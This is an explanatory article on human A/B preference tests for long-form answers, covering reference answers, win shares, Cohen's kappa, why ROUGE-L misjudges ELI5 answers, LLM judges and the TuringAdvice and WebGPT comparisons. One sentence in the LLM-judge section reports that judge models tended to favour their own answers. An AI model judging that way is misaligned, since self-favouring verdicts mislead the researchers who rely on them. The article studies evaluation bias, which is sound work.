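# Human pairwise preference tests for long generated answers, and the effect of reference answers

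## Long answers, reference answers and the A/B test

In a human pairwise preference test, or A/B test, a person reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. Researchers collect many of these judgments to find out which text-generating system people prefer. They use the test mainly for long-form answers, which are generated answers of a paragraph or more to open-ended questions. Short answers rarely need it because a program can check them, for example by looking for the word "Canberra" in an answer about the capital of Australia. But nobody can list in advance every acceptable explanation of why something happens.

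Many of these evaluations also include a reference answer, a human-written answer to the same question that researchers use as a standard of comparison. Papers often call it a gold answer.

### ELI5 and the open-ended question

Much of the research takes its questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where users ask for explanations that a young child could follow. One user asked why stale Oreos go soft while stale bread goes hard. The paper *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) includes a reply explaining that an Oreo is drier than the air, so it takes up water and softens, while a loaf is moister than the air, so it loses water and dries out. The writer of the reply also suggests keeping a slice of bread with the cookies.

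A very different reply could be just as good. It might explain that sugar attracts water, or that the starch in bread stiffens with age even when little water escapes, and it might leave out the tip. It could be twice as long or open with an everyday comparison. The writer of a long answer has to choose what to include and how much detail to give, and readers can reasonably accept many combinations of those choices. "What causes traffic?" is another ELI5 question with many plausible answers, as Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) point out in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*.

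Researchers define long-form question answering in different ways. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) uses a fairly strict definition, in which a long-form question expresses one well-defined need for information and takes several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description to answer. This excludes requests for personal advice or creative writing, bundles of loosely related questions, and anything that a single fact or a yes or no would settle.

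To build the ELI5 dataset, Fan and colleagues collected threads posted up to July 2018. They kept a question if it and at least one reply each had at least two more upvotes than downvotes. About 272,000 questions passed. The highest-scoring reply became the reference answer, although 63% of the threads had at least one other reply that met the same threshold. The references average 130 words, compared with about 14 in MS MARCO, an earlier dataset of answers to search queries. Other versions of ELI5 exist, including one used by Krishna and colleagues that has about 12 gold answers per question, whereas the original evaluation used one. Researchers still train and test models on ELI5 questions, as in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025).

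### Where reference answers come from

Forum posts are free and plentiful, but their quality is uneven. Fan and colleagues read 500 of the ELI5 references and judged that 94.5% fully addressed the question. The failures they reproduce include a reply that does little more than advise someone whose vision sometimes goes white for a moment to see a doctor, and another whose writer ends by admitting that it has become useless. Forum answers to the same question are also not independent. Krishna and colleagues note that Reddit users can read earlier replies before they write, and may prefer adding a new angle to repeating what is already there.

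Researchers can instead pay people to write reference answers. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the answers in MS MARCO and in NarrativeQA, a dataset about books and films, but those answers are mostly short. Longer references usually come from professionals. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), experts with at least five years of relevant work drafted each answer, and at least two more experts reviewed it for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The team also kept the references to 150 to 400 words and avoided bullet points and headings, so that the layout would not resemble a chatbot's. Even so, the team acknowledges that one expert answer cannot represent everything a good answer might contain.

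*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, takes its references from actual work. The professionals who supplied them had an average of 14 years of experience and took about seven hours per task. Many of the references are spreadsheets or slide decks rather than prose, but the researchers compare them with AI output in much the same way.

### Three roles for a reference

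According to the survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), almost all the common automatic metrics compare a system's output with one or more reference answers. The closer the output is to the references, the higher its score. ROUGE-L, for example, measures the longest sequence of words that the output shares, in order, with the reference. Gehrmann et al. warn that similarity becomes a less dependable guide as the task becomes more open-ended, because a handful of references can cover only a small part of the acceptable answers.

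Researchers can also compare the reference answer directly with a generated one. They show people both answers, without saying which is which, and ask them to choose. The result estimates how often readers prefer the system's answers to a human writer's.

The reference answer can also be an aid. The rater compares two other answers and can consult the reference, perhaps because the subject is unfamiliar. The rater doesn't judge the reference itself.

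The same text may serve more than one of these purposes. Krishna and colleagues scored their system's answers against the gold answers with ROUGE-L, then used the longest gold answer for each question as the opponent in a human comparison. A poor reference lowers the metric scores of good answers that differ from it, is easy to beat as an opponent, and can lead every rater into the same mistake when used as an aid.

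### One judgment, and many

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) includes the question of why people go bald on top of the head but keep the hair at the sides. Answer A, written by a language model, explains that the follicles on top are more sensitive to a hormone called DHT, and adds exposure to the sun as a second cause. Answer B, written by a Reddit user, details a single hypothesis that growth of the skull and muscles during puberty stretches a band of tissue across the scalp. A rater in a blind test doesn't know who wrote each answer and has to decide whether two causes are better than one theory explained in detail, and whether any of it is true.

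Krishna and colleagues used a typical procedure. Twenty volunteers, most of them computer science graduate students, saw a question with two answers in random order. They judged which answered the question better, which was more coherent and which was more factually correct. Those short of time gave priority to the first judgment. Volunteers could call a tie and could use a search engine, though the researchers suggested keeping to Wikipedia.

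Some raters may favour whichever answer they read first. Random order puts each system first about half the time, so this habit favours neither overall. Removing the labels keeps raters from voting for or against an answer because a machine wrote it, but the text can still reveal its source. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name in the GDPval comparisons.

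Researchers usually summarize the judgments as a win share, the fraction of comparisons without a tie that one side wins. Suppose 100 judgments give 48 wins to A, 32 to B and 20 ties. A's win share is 48 / (48 + 32), or 60%. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) follows this rule and reports the rate of ties separately. Some papers instead add ties to wins, which would give A 68% in this example, so readers need to know which rule was used to interpret a percentage.

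The win share is a system-level measure of which system is better on average. A verdict on the two baldness answers is an item-level judgment about one pair. Neither gives an absolute grade. The volunteers told Krishna and colleagues that both answers were very good in some pairs and both were very poor in others, but the recorded choice doesn't distinguish these cases.

One of the collections that Jahan and colleagues draw on has preferences inferred from forum votes rather than from an A/B test. If a later comment ends up with a higher score than an earlier one, the later comment is recorded as preferred, even if no reader compared the two side by side.

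### Who judges

A rater is anyone who judges answers. Some are volunteers, like the graduate students above, but many are crowdworkers, who are paid per small task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. When Krishna and colleagues hired workers there to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, they paid four cents a pair and accepted only people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. Workers who pass filters like these have a record of acceptable work but may not know biology or law.

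A domain expert is a rater with training or work experience in the subject of the question. Xu and colleagues found their experts on the freelancing site Upwork and required at least a bachelor's degree in the field and work experience in it, for instance as a teacher.

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers use to score answers or choose between them, usually because human judging is slow and expensive. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for instance, the judge compares an AI system's work with an expert's reference, without being told which is which, and picks one or declares a tie.

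### Reliability and validity

Judgments can lack reliability or validity, whoever makes them. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments of the same pair agree. Validity is how far a judgment reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) stress in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement between raters is evidence only of reliability. Raters can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way.

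The distinction between random and systematic error comes from the theory of educational and psychological testing, which Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply to text generation in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. An observed score is the true score plus error. Random error varies between measurements and cancels out over many of them, while systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time. In their example, a language exam whose marking scheme rewards specialist knowledge consistently underrates people who speak the language well but lack that knowledge.

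Suppose that careful, impartial readers would choose system A's answer 60% of the time. An A/B test samples only some of those choices, so by luck it may include too many or too few votes for A. If the judgments are independent, the usual size of this error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / *n*, where *n* is the number of judgments. This is about 10 percentage points for 25 judgments and 1 point for 2,500.

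Now suppose that all the raters are biased toward longer answers, and that system B writes longer ones. In a quarter of the cases where an impartial reader would have chosen A, these raters choose B, so A's expected win share drops from 60% to 45%. Roughly two-thirds of repeated tests would fall within the ranges below.

| Independent judgments | A's win share, impartial raters | A's win share, raters who share the bias |
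|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50–70% | 35–55% |
| 100 | 55–65% | 40–50% |
| 2,500 | 59–61% | 44–46% |

More judgments narrow the range in both columns, but with biased raters the range narrows around the wrong number. After 2,500 judgments from biased raters, a researcher would confidently conclude that B is better. A second test with similar raters would give the same result, so the measurement is reliable but not valid.

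Averaging also doesn't correct some kinds of carelessness. If otherwise impartial raters get tired and choose at random on one pair in five, A's expected win share falls from 60% to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%, or 58%. A stays ahead, but collecting more judgments will not recover the two points.

### Kappa

The simplest check on reliability is to give two raters the same pairs and count how often they agree. The raw count is flattering, because two people who both tossed coins between A and B would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

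$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance, as Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

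Say that two raters judge the same 100 pairs, without ties, as follows.

| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Rater 1 prefers B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. For chance agreement, imagine that each rater kept the same overall proportions but handed out the votes without reading anything. Both would pick A with probability 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, and both would pick B with probability 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54, and

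$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} = \frac{0.16}{0.46} \approx 0.35.$$

Agreement on 70% of the pairs is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If the raters could also call ties, chance agreement would include a third product, the probability that both call a tie by chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per pair of answers. Its observed agreement is the share of all possible pairs of raters who gave the same verdict. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement, and it works with numerical ratings as well as simple choices. It can also handle missing judgments, so *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) recommends it when some raters have skipped some items.

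## Why a system can outscore human references on a metric and lose to them with readers

An automatic metric gives the same text the same score every time, so it is perfectly reliable, but that does not make it valid. In 2021 Krishna and colleagues built a system whose answers scored higher on ROUGE-L than the longest human-written references. When readers compared the two, they preferred the references by more than four to one.

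### How ROUGE-L works

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced the metric as a way to score summaries. The words in the longest shared sequence have to be in the same order but need not be adjacent. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the generated text gives precision. ROUGE-L combines the two, and if they count equally the formula is

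$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{words in the shared sequence}}{\text{words in the reference} + \text{words in the generated text}}.$$

In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order, so it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares only two in order and scores 0.5. The metric therefore partly accounts for word order, but it doesn't account for meaning, since "police thanked the gunman" would also score 0.75.

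If a question has several references, the program scores the text against each one and keeps the highest result. Papers usually multiply the scores by 100.

Lin tested the metric on summaries of set lengths, from about 10 words to 400, so systems could gain little by writing more. Long-form answers have no set length, and two good ones may be worded very differently.

### The system and its scores

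Krishna and colleagues' system retrieved seven Wikipedia passages for each question, and a language model with 486 million parameters then wrote the answer. A separate test indicated that the system made little use of the passages. The researchers had trained the model first on about 28,000 books published before 1919 and then on ELI5. In April 2021 the system led the ELI5 leaderboard of KILT, a benchmark for tasks that require outside knowledge.

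The team ran the model in two settings. At each step, the model drew the next word from the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities added up to 60% in one setting and 90% in the other. The 60% setting produces more predictable text and had the higher ROUGE-L score. The table gives scores on the 1,507 validation questions, which the team held back from training.

| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
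|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system | 16.1 |
| A human answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest reference answer | 21.2 |
| The new system, 60% setting | 24.4 |
| The best-matching pair of reference answers | 26.2 |

The researchers scored the longest reference against the other references for the same question, which numbered about 11 on average. The last row is the highest score that any two references for a question achieved against each other. The system beat the longest reference but not this best pair, which is a demanding human bound because the pair is chosen after all the references have been scored.

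Two details make the system's lead look less solid. KILT also reports a score based on shared single words in any order, and the longest reference led on it, 26.7 to 25.6. The system also had one more text to match, because the program could compare the system's answer with every reference but could not compare the longest reference with itself. Lin's software corrects for this by leaving out each reference in turn and averaging the results, so that human and system answers are compared with the same number of references. Krishna and colleagues describe no such correction. With about a dozen references per question, the advantage is probably small.

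The absolute scores are also close together, with only five points between the longest reference and a human answer to a different, randomly chosen question. The order can reverse on individual questions. For a question about protecting electronics in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electric fields, the human answer scored 18.6, while an answer from an unrelated thread about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scored 19.4.

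### Where the points come from

Length is part of the explanation. Krishna and colleagues cut all of the system's answers to their first tenth, first fifth and so on, and scored what remained. The score rose from 17.4 at an average of 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 22.2 at 56 tokens, 23.4 at 93, and 24.4 for the full answers, which averaged 187.

A longer text has more chances to contain the reference's words in the right order. To measure the effect of length alone, the team repeated the first tenth of each answer ten times, restoring the original length without adding new content. This raised the score from 17.4 to 18.2. Repetition therefore recovered less than one of the seven points between the shortest version and the full answer, and the rest required different words.

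Length helps to explain why the system beat its rivals, since an ELI5 model similar to one of them wrote answers of about 59 words. Length doesn't explain why the system beat the longest reference, because the system was already ahead of that reference at 56 tokens. According to figures that Xu and colleagues compiled, human answers in the later A/B test averaged 300 words and the system's averaged 182. At these lengths, extra words may well lower the score, since both texts' lengths are in the denominator of the metric's formula. With a 130-word reference, a 182-word answer that shares a sequence of 35 words with it scores 22.4, and a 300-word answer would need to share about 48 words to score the same.

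A system can also gain points by repeating words from the question, because people who answer a question about boats tend to use the word "boats". In the 60% setting, 13.4% of the nouns, names and numbers in the system's answers also appeared in the question, compared with 8.3% in human answers. In the 90% setting, the system's share was 9.1%, and ROUGE-L fell to 22.6. The two settings differ in other ways, so less copying may not explain the whole drop. The clearest evidence that repetition raises the score comes from copying the question five times. The result is roughly 85 words long and contains no answer, but it scored within 1.2 points of the longest reference.

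Reddit users who avoid repeating earlier replies also make the references less alike, so each reference matches the others less well than an independently written answer might. As evidence, Krishna and colleagues retrieved the seven most similar questions in the training data. The best-matching answer to any of them scored 28.5, compared with 26.2 for the best pair of references from the same thread. Some of this gap may come from choosing the best match out of a larger pool. Using only the longest answer to the single most similar training question avoids that problem. That answer scored 20.7, almost as high as the longest answer from the references' own thread.

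A made-up example shows how these effects can combine. Suppose three people explain why the sky is blue in ten words each:

- the sky is blue because air scatters short wavelengths most
- sunlight hits gas molecules so the sky is blue overhead
- the daytime sky is blue since violet gets absorbed higher

Any two of them share only "the sky is blue", which is four words in order, so each scores 2 × 4 / 20, or 0.4, against the others. Now take those four words and add two from each reference, keeping them in order:

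- hits so the daytime sky is blue scatters gets most

This text shares six words, in the same order, with each of the three references, so it scores 2 × 6 / 20 = 0.6 against all of them. That is 50% higher than any human answer's score, even though the text explains nothing.

No real system writes like that, but a language model tends in the same direction. It has learned which words usually appear in answers to a given kind of question, and it favours them. A person with one explanation in mind will use the words specific to that explanation, and most of those won't appear in anyone else's answer.

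### What readers preferred

Krishna and colleagues suspected that the scores were misleading, so they ran an A/B test comparing the system's answers with the longest references. The raters were 20 volunteers, although some later papers, including the one by Xu and colleagues, call them crowdworkers.

| Setting | Judgment | Prefer system | Prefer reference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Answers the question better | 29 (14%) | 138 (68%) | 36 (18%) |
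| 60% | More coherent | 8 (7%) | 77 (71%) | 23 (21%) |
| 60% | More factually correct | 2 (2%) | 65 (76%) | 19 (22%) |
| 90% | Answers the question better | 49 (17%) | 203 (72%) | 31 (11%) |
| 90% | More coherent | 14 (13%) | 65 (61%) | 27 (25%) |
| 90% | More factually correct | 6 (6%) | 78 (72%) | 24 (22%) |

On the main question, the references' win share was 83% in the 60% setting and 81% in the 90% setting. If the judgments were independent, the usual sampling error on the first figure is about 3 percentage points, which is too small for chance to explain the references' lead.

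The system's answers can start well and then stop making sense, which puts off people who read them through. Asked why almost all boats are white, the system began sensibly with cost and ease of cleaning. It then said that many boats have "an airbreathing function" that would be handy for a pirate, and finished by imitating a Reddit edit agreeing with other people's replies. Much of this answer is on topic and in the right style, so it can still match words in a reference answer.

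These results describe a system from 2021, and raters have since preferred the answers of some newer systems to human references.

### From the votes to the metric

Krishna and colleagues concluded that ROUGE-L is not a meaningful way to evaluate long-form answers. Their comparison with the references supports this through the following argument:

1. A valid measure of answer quality gives a higher average score to one set of answers than to another if the first set is clearly better.
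2. ROUGE-L gave the system's answers a higher average score than the longest references.
3. Readers preferred the longest references by more than four to one.
4. A preference that strong shows that the references were clearly better.
5. So ROUGE-L is not a valid measure of the quality of these answers.

The researchers measured scores and votes, but there are two good reasons to question whether the answers readers preferred were better.

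The volunteers often couldn't check the facts. Most of them studied computer science, and the questions covered history, politics and biology, so a confident but wrong reference could have beaten a correct answer from the system. This seriously weakens the verdicts on factual correctness, and the 65 to 2 result in particular shouldn't be read as a measure of accuracy. It affects the overall preference less, because random guesses shrink a real difference instead of creating one. For the 138 to 29 result to become a draw, about 55 of the 138 votes for the reference would have to be mistakes, with no mistakes in the other direction. Readers can also judge coherence without knowing the subject, and the references won on coherence by 77 to 8.

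The other reason is length. The opponent was always the longest reference, and its length may have impressed readers. Xu and colleagues later reanalysed the 419 judgments from both settings that were not ties. The human answer won 81% of them and the longer answer won 61%, so length predicts readers' choices much less well than human authorship does.

These two percentages also limit how much length can explain. Both count the pairs in which a longer human answer won, so subtracting one from the other cancels those pairs out. The remaining 20 points are the share of pairs in which a shorter human answer won minus the share in which a longer system answer won. The system won only 19% of all pairs, so longer system answers won at most 19%. Therefore, even when the human answer was shorter, it won at least 39 times for every 19 losses, or about two-thirds of the time.

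Length may still have widened the margin. The longest of a dozen replies also tends to come from a writer who made some effort, so a test against an ordinary reply might have been closer. But neither objection is nearly strong enough to reverse the result, and the argument holds for this system and these references.

However, this result establishes a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion. It compares people with a machine, while researchers mostly use ROUGE-L to compare one machine with another. A metric could underrate all human writing and still rank systems correctly. The rest of the case depends on the copied question. Repeating a question five times clearly doesn't answer it, but this beat both RAG and BART + DPR on the validation data. On KILT's hidden test questions, it scored 16.9, ahead of RAG at 14.1 and just behind BART + DPR at 17.4.

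Deliberate nonsense is an extreme case, though, and the evidence from ordinary output is less clear. The volunteers also compared the system's two settings. The 60% setting had the higher ROUGE-L, and the volunteers more often judged its answers better, by 65 to 48, but that gap could be due to chance. But they found the 90% setting more coherent, by 79 to 42.

### Twelve metrics against human choices

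Xu and colleagues tested the point more broadly in 2023. They gathered 3,478 human judgments of overall quality from their own domain experts, the volunteers of Krishna and colleagues, and the raters who had evaluated WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. For each pair of answers, they checked whether a metric gave the higher score to the one the person had chosen, which would happen half the time by chance.

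They tried 12 metrics. Three of these, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT, compare an answer with references. BERTScore and BLEURT use language models to recognise similar meanings in different words. Others need no reference and measure how repetitive or predictable the text is, how well it fits the question, or whether source documents support it. The team also trained three metrics directly on human preferences.

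| Method | Experts' pairs | WebGPT: human v. system | WebGPT: system v. system | Krishna et al.: human v. system | Krishna et al.: system v. system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 58% | 53% | 53% | 43% | 52% |
| BERTScore | 57% | 57% | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| BLEURT | 62% | 52% | 54% | 42% | 56% |
| RankGen (fit to the question) | 60% | 58% | 52% | 63% | 54% |
| Longformer (trained on preferences) | 67% | 62% | 59% | 60% | 62% |
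| Always choose the longer answer | 68% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 48% |

None of the 12 metrics reliably predicted which answer people preferred. On the human and system answers from 2021, all three reference-based metrics did worse than chance, so the reversal that Krishna and colleagues found in the averages also appears in individual pairs. The table also fills the gap in their argument by showing that ROUGE-L is almost no help in choosing between two system answers, where it agreed with people 52% or 53% of the time.

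Human raters don't always agree with one another, so a metric shouldn't be expected to match them on every pair. Xu and colleagues estimate that their experts agreed on about 80% of pairs, and the WebGPT team reported 73% for its raters. The best metrics fell well short of both figures. On the experts' pairs, only one trained metric, at 69%, did better than always choosing the longer answer.

Some metrics matched raters' judgments of a single quality better than their overall preferences. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents, matched 69% of the WebGPT raters' verdicts on factual support, though that test had only 149 pairs. On overall preference, it matched 50% and 54%. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring qualities such as factuality and completeness separately instead of using one overall score.

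### When overlap with a reference does work

ROUGE-L fails more in some cases than in others. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate 2,079 answers from seven language models for correctness and informativeness, and calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and each metric. A correlation of 1 means the metric and the ratings give the same order of answers, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

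ROUGE-L's overall correlation varied across the three datasets the questions came from. It was 0.56 on WikiEval, which has factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, 0.11 on ASQA, which has ambiguous factual questions, and −0.08 on ANTIQUE, which has open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers. Xian and colleagues attribute the difference between WikiEval and ANTIQUE to how open the questions are. If a good answer has to contain certain facts, it will share names, numbers and terms with a good reference. ROUGE-L had almost no correlation on ANTIQUE, which is the closest of the three datasets to ELI5.

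An even simpler method did well on ASQA, a dataset in which each question comes with a list of short correct answers. A program checks how many of them the long answer contains. This check had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings, far above ROUGE-L and higher than two of the three language models the team tried as judges with the same basic instructions. It only works if someone has listed the short answers in advance, which is impossible for a question such as why boats are white.

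Xian and colleagues also found that ROUGE-L scores fell as answers got longer, the opposite of what Krishna and colleagues saw. Both results are possible because extra words raise the score only while they add matches quickly enough, and after that they lower it. The length at which this happens depends on the length and content of the references. ROUGE-L therefore has no fixed bias towards long or short answers that a researcher could subtract.

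Recent results in applied settings are also mixed. *Lexara-RF* (2026), a study of chat agents that help people analyse data, reports correlations with human judgment of 0.18 for BLEU, an older word-matching metric, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore. But *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), which deals with systems that answer from retrieved documents, found that METEOR, a word-matching metric that some researchers consider obsolete, tracked human ratings surprisingly well. A measure from the RAGChecker toolkit, which breaks the reference into separate claims and checks how many of them the answer contains, did better still. Comparing an answer with a reference can thus be informative if the claims in the two texts are compared and the question has a fairly definite answer.

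### LLM judges

Most newer evaluations replace the word-matching formula with an LLM judge, which is a large improvement on open-ended questions. When Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 score the ANTIQUE answers, its overall correlation with human ratings was 0.83, or 0.85 with more detailed instructions, compared with −0.08 for ROUGE-L. These overall figures probably make the judge look somewhat better than it is. When GPT-4 had the detailed instructions, its correlation with human ratings within a single model's answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, so some of the overall agreement seems to come from telling strong models from weak ones, which is easier than ranking answers of similar quality.

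The advantage varied with the dataset. On ASQA, GPT-4o scored 0.42, Claude 3.5 0.33 and Gemini 2.0 0.32. The GPT-4 judge scored 0.55 there with detailed instructions. On WikiEval it scored 0.51 with the basic instructions and 0.49 with the detailed ones, both slightly below ROUGE-L's 0.56. The judges also tended to favour their own answers.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers in English and Chinese. The English questions are recent ones from ELI5, and the Chinese ones come from practice papers and entrance examinations. To make the answers difficult to separate, the team paired human answers with similar votes or marks, and paired machine answers from two models of similar ability. Raters compared each pair with an expert-checked reference and could call a tie.

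Three new raters with doctorates matched the benchmark's verdicts on 79.9% of pairs, averaged over the two languages. ROUGE, in a version that counts shared single words and ignores their order, matched 52.6%. BERTScore matched 53.3%, and always choosing the longer answer matched 47.7%. Among the LLM judges, OpenAI's o1-mini reached 60.9% and GPT-5 reached 62.5%. Within ChatEval, a method that combines several judgments, GPT-4o matched 70.7% of the English verdicts, against 61.7% on its own, but only 49.9% of the Chinese ones.

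ROUGE did little better than chance, even though the benchmark should suit it. Raters were told to pick out the key information in the reference and judge which answer contained more of it, which is close to what an overlap metric is supposed to estimate. Fan, Ling and colleagues explain that two long answers on one topic share many words with the reference whether or not they make its main points, and that the important words are a small part of the total.

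Part of the judges' shortfall comes from ties. On English pairs that people had called equal, GPT-4o agreed only 9.2% of the time, because it nearly always named a winner. Removing the tied pairs raised o1-mini's agreement from 60.9% to 65.8% and ROUGE's from 52.6% to 55.7%. The pairs are also harder than those in most tests. GPT-5 matched 68.9% of the expert preferences that Xu and colleagues had collected, and one open model, Qwen2.5-32B, matched 74.2%, not far below the experts' own agreement of about 80%. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5, so LLM judges may now score higher.

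Fan, Ling and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two judges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and found that in most errors the judge either missed the key points or didn't mark an answer down for irrelevant or incorrect material. In another example, GPT-4o compared two answers to the question of why swear words exist and why saying them feels good. One answer explained that the words have power because they are taboo, which was also the reference's explanation of the good feeling. The other discussed how ideas of offensive language have changed since the Middle Ages. GPT-4o chose the second, saying it had more topics in common with the reference.

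## The reference answer as the opponent in a human comparison

When people compare a system's answer directly with a reference answer, the result depends on who wrote the reference as well as on the system. In 2021, readers preferred the longest Reddit answers to those of Krishna and colleagues' system by more than four to one. Newer systems often win, sometimes against professionals. It is tempting to describe such a win as "better than humans", but that could mean any of three things:

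- The system's answers are better than the particular references in the test.
- They are better than what a typical person would write.
- They are better than the best answer a person could write.

The votes are direct evidence only about the references in the test. They are also evidence about typical people if typical people wrote the references under ordinary conditions. To compare a system with the best human answers, researchers would have to find or commission those answers, for example by giving several specialists plenty of time and asking other specialists to pick the best result.

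"Typical person" also needs a definition. Most adults couldn't say much about why hair follicles respond to a hormone, but people on Reddit choose which questions to answer, so even a randomly chosen reply probably comes from someone who knows more about the question than most people do.

### Why the same system can win and lose

Suppose a system's answers are always better than 80% of the answers people write to the same question, and raters always recognise the better answer. The system beats a randomly chosen human answer 80% of the time. To beat the best of three human answers, it has to beat all three, which happens 0.8³ = 51% of the time. It beats the best of twelve 0.8¹² = 7% of the time. The table adds a weaker and a stronger system.

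| Human opponent | System better than 50% of human answers | System better than 80% | System better than 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer chosen at random | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| The best of 3 | 13% | 51% | 86% |
| The best of 12 | 0.02% | 7% | 54% |

Each column describes one system. A report could accurately say that the system in the middle column beats human writers by four to one, draws with them, or loses to them by thirteen to one.

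Real results are less extreme, partly because raters make mistakes. If raters chose the better answer only 80% of the time, the 7% in the middle column would become 0.07 × 0.8 + 0.93 × 0.2, or 24%, and the 80% would become 68%. Researchers also often choose the reply with the most votes as the reference, and it may not be the best one.

### Top advice on Reddit

In *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) measured how much difference this selection makes. They tested whether language models could advise people who had described real problems on Reddit. One was a student who panicked at the sight of dead animals and whose teacher wouldn't let her skip a dissection. They took 200 popular requests from late October and early November 2020 and used the highest-scoring reply to each as the reference.

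Three Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification exam read each request with two pieces of advice. They chose the more helpful one without knowing where either came from, and the majority vote decided the winner. They couldn't choose a tie, so a system as good as the references would score 50%.

| Advice compared with the top Reddit reply | Share of requests won |
|---|---|
| Second-highest-scoring Reddit reply | 41% |
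| T5, trained further on 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice | 14.5% |
| Grover-Mega, also trained on Reddit advice | 4.5% |
| GPT-3, without such training | 4% |
| Top reply to the most similar earlier request | 4% |
| Stock phrases, such as a suggestion to get a lawyer | 2.5% |

The first row is the most useful for interpreting the others. A system that wrote exactly as well as Reddit's second-placed advisers would be preferred to the top reply only 41% of the time, and one that matched the average reply would probably do worse. Losing to the top reply therefore doesn't show that a system is worse than people in general. But T5 scored so far below 41% that it was clearly worse than the second-placed advisers.

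The fifth row also contains human writing. People had voted these replies to the top of their own threads, but they addressed somebody else's problem and did no better than GPT-3. A reference needs to come from a capable writer and fit the exact question.

The majority rule may make the margins look wider than they were in the individual votes. If each worker had independently chosen T5's advice 24% of the time on every request, T5 would have won the majority on about 14.5% of requests. Its share of the individual votes could therefore have been as high as 24%, which matters when comparing this result with studies that count single judgments.

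### WebGPT's two human opponents

A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) compared one system's answers with those of two groups of human writers. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, quoted passages from the web pages it found and cited them in its answers. It learned to do this partly from about 6,000 demonstrations by paid contractors, who researched and answered questions with the same text-based browser as the model. Most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, and a demonstration took them about 15 minutes.

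One test compared WebGPT's answers with answers that these demonstrators had written to the same ELI5 questions, which were kept out of the training. Both sets of answers kept their citations. Raters could read the quoted sources and judged whether they supported each claim, so they didn't have to research the subject themselves. They preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time, with each tie counting as half a win.

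In the other test, the opponent was the highest-voted Reddit answer. Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's citations because Reddit answers rarely have any, and the citations would have shown which answer was which. They also hired new raters who had not seen the detailed criteria, and gave them short instructions to choose the answer that would help the questioner more. These raters had to check facts with a search engine. WebGPT's answers won 69% of the time, with each tie again counted as half a win.

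The researchers consider the test against the demonstrators more meaningful than the test against Reddit answers, because WebGPT and the demonstrators both gave sources that raters could check, wrote in a similar style and followed similar criteria. Reddit users may want an original, simplified explanation, which WebGPT had not learned to write, and many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies. Some Reddit answers also relied on links that the raters were told not to open, which may have lost them votes.

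The results suggest that the demonstrators were stronger opponents than the top Reddit answers. A 69% preference over the Reddit answers is odds of 2.2 to 1, and a 56% preference over the demonstrators' answers is odds of 1.3 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 1.75 to 1, or a 64% chance, that a demonstrator's answer would beat a top Reddit answer. This estimate is rough because it assumes that odds combine as they do in chess ratings, and because the two tests differed in their raters, instructions and treatment of citations.

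Nakano and colleagues contrast WebGPT's 69% with 23% for Krishna and colleagues' system, counting ties as half. WebGPT was surely the better system, but some of the 46-point gap could come from differences between the two tests. Krishna and colleagues used the longest Reddit answer as the opponent, not the one with the most votes, and their raters were student volunteers.

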